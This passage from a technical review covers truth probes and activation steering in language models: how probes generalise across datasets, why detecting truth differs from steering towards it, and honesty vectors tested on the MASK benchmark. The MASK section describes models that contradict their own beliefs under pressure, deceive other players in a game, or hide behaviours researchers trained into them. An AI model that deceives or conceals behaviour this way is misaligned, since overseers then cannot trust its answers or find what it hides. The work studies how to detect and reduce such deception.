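Probes trained on the 41 datasets averaged about 70% accuracy on kinds of task that were absent from training. The mean-difference probe beat two other methods on seven of the eight test datasets: asking the model directly (with a few worked examples where the texts were short enough) and classifying answers by the probability the model gave them. The exception was CoPA, where the probability method scored 72.5%. Probes trained the same way reached 77.1% on Mistral-7B and 73.9% on Llama-2-13B-Chat.

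Accuracy generally rose as Liu and colleagues added more kinds of task, but ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800. The penguin and bat example shows why this could happen. More examples from one dataset repeat the same patterns, which a different dataset can cancel out. Several of the training datasets consist of yes/no questions where the false example is the opposite answer, so "yes" and "no" don't indicate whether an answer is true unless one of them is correct more often.

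The results for Natural Questions and TriviaQA are less impressive than the label "unseen task" suggests, because one training task used answers from the same two datasets, which GPT-4 had rewritten as full sentences. GPT-4 also wrote the false answers in both the short and long versions. SciQ is a better test because its false answers come from the original exam questions. The mean-difference probe rose from 49.8% to 82.6% on SciQ.

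A probe can gain a lot of accuracy from the peculiarities of one dataset. Logistic regression scored 64.0% on XSum after training on other kinds of task, and 65.6% when the training data also included summaries from CNN/Daily Mail. Adding examples from XSum itself raised its accuracy to 90.2%. GPT-4 wrote the false summaries for both datasets under the same instructions, so the probe must have learned something from XSum that CNN/Daily Mail did not provide.

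Liu and colleagues conclude that a universal direction "may indeed exist". Their results support a weaker version of the optimistic explanation, in which a model has a general signal of truth but TruthfulQA alone is a poor way to find it.

They also applied the probes trained on 41 datasets to a fine-tuned copy of Llama-2-7B-Chat without refitting them. Average accuracy rose from 69.2% to 75.2% for logistic regression and from 70.5% to 74.5% for the mean difference. A truth direction can therefore still work for detection after further training, which makes it more plausible that related models could also share steering vectors.

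### Why detecting truth is not the same as steering towards it

Liu and colleagues did not steer with any of their directions, and a direction that detects truth well may steer badly. A probe needs only a correlation between activations and truth, while a steering vector has to change something that the rest of the model uses to choose its words. For a small push of strength α along a direction θ, the change in some output, such as the log probability of the correct answer, is roughly

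$$\Delta \approx \alpha\, w^{\top}\theta$$

Here *w* is the direction the later layers respond to most strongly. If θ is perpendicular to *w*, steering along θ changes nothing, even if a probe along θ is always right.

Logistic regression can also use features unrelated to truth to cancel noise, which is a problem for steering. Suppose one coordinate of the activations records truth plus answer length, and another records length alone. Subtracting the second from the first leaves only truth, so the best probe has the weights (1, −1). If true and false answers are equally long on average, the mean difference is (1, 0). Steering along the probe's weights would raise the first coordinate but also lower the second, which might just make the answers shorter. This could be why the mean difference steered LLaMA-7B better than the probe's weights.

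A direct test would be to steer Llama-2-7B-Chat along the mean difference from the 41 datasets and, separately, along the one from TruthfulQA, then compare the two sets of answers it writes to SciQ questions.

### Steering can divert attention

Even a vector that points towards truth could lower accuracy through its side effects. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, studied one such effect. An attention head compares a "query" vector from the current token with a "key" vector from each earlier token, and the better the match, the more information the head takes from that token. Some methods steer by adding a vector *r* to the queries. This changes the matching score for a token with key *k* by

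$$\delta = \frac{\lambda\, r^{\top}k}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where λ is the strength and *d* is the length of the query vector. If δ were the same for every earlier token, nothing would change, because only differences between scores matter. But keys differ, so some tokens gain attention and others lose it.

Suppose an attention head places 80% of its attention on the word "Nile" in a question about the river. If steering lowers that word's score by one relative to all the others, its share of the attention falls to about 60%. Luo and colleagues found that such losses can matter because heads concentrate their attention on a few tokens. In texts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 received 80% of the attention. Stronger steering moved attention away from these tokens more often.

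The SKOP paper measured truthfulness on TruthfulQA and general ability on ARC (science questions), HellaSwag and GSM8K (school mathematics). Removing the parts of the vector that affected attention most restored general ability but eliminated most of the truthfulness gain. SKOP instead removes only the parts that shift attention from important tokens to unimportant ones. Across the paper's tests, it cut the loss in general ability by a factor of five to seven and kept over 95% of the steering effect.

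Some of the damage outside TruthfulQA may therefore be avoidable without fitting a vector on new questions. The evidence applies only indirectly to ITI, which changes the outputs of attention heads, not their queries. Its changes reach the queries of later layers, but also affect everything else in those layers.

### Steering vectors for other behaviours

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested whether steering vectors carry over to new conditions, using 40 datasets that included TruthfulQA. Most of the others cover attitudes and personality traits, such as a desire for power or an interest in music. Each question had two options, and they added the steering vector, a mean difference in activations, to the residual stream at one layer.

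They steered at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and recorded the difference between the model's scores for the two options at each strength. Their measure, steerability, is the slope of a line fitted to these differences. If the difference is −1 at a strength of −1, 0.5 without steering and 2 at a strength of 1, the steerability is 1.5. A negative slope means that the vector pushes the model the wrong way. This happened for almost half of the questions on several datasets, so the average can improve even when many answers get worse.

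Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. Datasets that were easy to steer on Llama-2-7B-Chat also tended to be easy to steer on Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, with a rank correlation of 0.77 on the original prompts and 0.59 on changed prompts. Squaring these correlations shows that one model's ranking accounts for 59% of the variation in the other's on the original prompts and about a third on the changed ones, so "mostly" fits only the original prompts. Even when two models rank the datasets similarly, steering on TruthfulQA can work much better on one of them.

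Tan and colleagues tested whether vectors carry over to new prompts by keeping the questions and adding an instruction. For TruthfulQA, the instruction was "You always respond truthfully" or "You always respond untruthfully". They measured the steerability of the old vector under the new prompt and divided it by the steerability of a vector fitted under that prompt. If the old vector's steerability is 1.2 and the refitted vector's is 1.5, the ratio is 0.8. The same ratio would be useful for ITI on trivia, because it would compare the TruthfulQA vector with one refitted on trivia, using the same test.

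Vectors that worked well under the original prompts usually worked under the new ones, though less effectively on average. The correlation between their effectiveness under the original and new prompts was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. Vectors carried over better when the unsteered model already behaved similarly under both prompts, but this relationship was weak. The correlation between the difference in behaviour and how well a vector carried over was −0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen, which accounts for about 7% and 21% of the variation.

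If the pattern also held for new questions, TruthfulQA vectors would probably transfer poorly to TriviaQA, because LLaMA-7B behaves very differently on the two tests. It often prefers the myth on TruthfulQA but chose the correct answer to nine out of ten TriviaQA questions. But Tan and colleagues changed only the prompts, and the correlation they found was weak, so their result is little basis for predictions about new questions.

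They also found that balancing the fitting data did not remove every bias. The desired answer was "Yes" as often as "No" during fitting, but on many datasets the vectors worked better when it was "Yes". In the toy example, balanced data can remove denial from the vector, but the vector may still affect the model differently depending on whether the right answer is a denial.

Tan and colleagues argue that a vector that works on the data used to fit it might be a good approximation only near that data, because any smooth function is close to a straight line over a small enough region. The optimistic explanation holds only if the direction keeps the same meaning across the whole activation space.

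### Different directions for different questions

*TruthFlow* argues for giving each question its own correction, based on a plot of Llama-2-7B-Chat's activations at the 13th layer, reduced from thousands of dimensions to two. For each question, an arrow runs from the average activation over an incorrect answer to the average over a correct one. Many arrows roughly follow the overall trend, but others point in different directions.

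Scattered arrows are weaker evidence against a shared truth direction than they seem, because the difference between two answers reflects their wording and subject as well as their truth. Suppose each arrow combines a truth part of length 1, shared by all questions, with a question-specific part of length 2 at right angles to the truth part. Every arrow would then be 63 degrees from the truth direction, yet steering along that direction would be right for every question. *TruthFlow* itself treats much of each difference as noise.

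Arrows that point backwards are harder to reconcile with a shared direction. The plot doesn't show how many there are, and a direction can look reversed in two dimensions but not in the full space. Researchers could use all the dimensions to count the questions whose own difference has a negative dot product with the average difference. A high count would support *TruthFlow*'s approach. They could then check whether those are the questions whose true answer affirms something surprising instead of denying a myth.

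### Shortcuts in TruthfulQA's answer options

The wording of the prepared answers could also inflate scores on TruthfulQA itself. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* describes an "odd-one-out" shortcut: when three options are versions of the same myth, a model can choose the fourth without knowing anything about the subject. For the mirror question, the options might be "seven years of bad luck", "bad luck for seven years", "seven unlucky years" and "nothing in particular".

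TurnTrout calculated that a decision tree could score 79.6% without seeing the questions, which is the best measurement of how much such cues could raise scores. The benchmark's makers acknowledged in January 2025 that the problem "could lead to inflated model scores". Their own tests in 2021 and 2022 had suggested that models weren't using such shortcuts much, but they think newer models might, or models given other prompts.

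The odd-one-out shortcut only works if the model sees all the options together, which it doesn't for ITI's MC1 and MC2 scores. But if true answers more often contain words like "no" or "nothing", a vector can still raise MC1 by making those words more probable. Such cues within single answers also affect the vector, because ITI is fitted on the same prepared answers.

The revised benchmark pairs each of its 791 questions with one correct and one incorrect answer. The incorrect answers were picked by hand to express the intended misconception and, where possible, to match the correct answer in format and length. With only two options, a model can no longer find the correct answer by picking the odd one out, and the matching reduces differences in length. But the correct answer may still be the one that denies the myth.

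Torop and colleagues tested ITI on this version and fitted separate vectors for each answer format. For multiple choice, they showed both options, randomly assigned the correct one to A or B, and fitted the vectors on those letters. For written answers, they used the benchmark's full lists of true and false answers. Here True\*Info is the share of answers that were both truthful and informative.

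| Model | Steering | Binary choice (%) | True\*Info (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 72.0 | 46.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ITI | 78.6 | 67.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Queries only | 84.4 | 65.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Values only | 79.0 | 83.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 83.5 | 67.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | ITI | 84.0 | 67.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Queries only | 86.8 | 75.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Values only | 86.0 | 82.7 |

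ITI still raised Llama's score by 6.6 points in the binary test, so repeated false options can't explain all of its success. It barely raised Gemma's score in either format.

The last two rows for each model come from Torop and colleagues' method, which steers the queries, the values (the information that a head passes on from each token) or both. Steering queries worked better for multiple choice, and steering values worked better for written answers. They suspect that shifting attention helps more when both answers are in the prompt, because the model can attend to the correct one. If so, a vector that improves choices between visible answers may work partly by directing attention to the correct one, which would help little when the model has to write its own answer.

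The 791 matched pairs could also be used to fit a vector for written answers. They would be enough for ITI and would contain fewer irrelevant differences than the full answer lists. Comparing this vector with the usual one on trivia questions would show how much those differences matter.

### Honesty vectors and the MASK benchmark

A vector fitted on other data can transfer much better if the new test measures the same behaviour. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski et al., 2026) fitted an honesty vector on 50 scenarios in which a model has made a specific mistake. In one, the model missed a security flaw in a code review, and the affected user now asks about the review. The model answers each scenario twice, with prompts identical except for a final instruction to report truthfully or to deflect.

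This design avoids much of the mixing shown in the penguin example, because the topic, the question and the facts are the same in both versions and the model writes both answers itself. Honest answers could still share features besides honesty, such as an apologetic tone.

Herbster and colleagues tested a fixed vector and two methods that steer only the tokens whose activations fall on the dishonest side of a threshold. One method moves these activations to a fixed point on the honest side, and the other mirrors them across the threshold. All three restored much of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct's honesty when a malicious prompt told it to be dishonest. The vector also significantly raised the model's score on MASK, which tests whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, reduced deception in a game with several AI players, and doubled the rate at which models revealed hidden behaviours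 that researchers had trained into them.

A model's "belief" here means roughly the answer it gives when nothing in the prompt encourages it to lie. A model can say what it believes and still be wrong. In an invented example, a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly when it is under no pressure to lie. Under pressure, it abandons 40 of its answers, 28 of them correct, and always replaces them with false ones. With honesty steering, it abandons only ten, seven of them correct.

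| Result on 100 questions | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps to its own answer under pressure | 60 | 90 |
| Correct under pressure | 42 | 63 |
| Correct without pressure | 70 | 70 |

Honesty rises by 30 points, and accuracy under pressure rises by 21 because the model stops withholding correct answers. Without pressure, accuracy stays the same. If the model has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, its honest answer is still wrong, and an honesty vector can't correct it. Tests such as Natural Questions and TriviaQA consist of plain questions that don't pressure the model to lie, so they correspond to the case without pressure.

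TruthfulQA falls between the two kinds of test. Its questions don't tell the model to lie, but they can lead it to repeat a myth even when its activations contain evidence of the right answer. A vector that makes a model less likely to repeat myths might not help much on a trivia question where the only problem is the model's low confidence in any answer.

Herbster and colleagues used MMLU and two tests of chat quality to check whether honesty steering harmed general ability. The fixed vector, which is the method closest to ITI, reduced it the most. The mirroring method preserved it best. Moving activations to a fixed point caused some loss when they steered Llama towards honesty.
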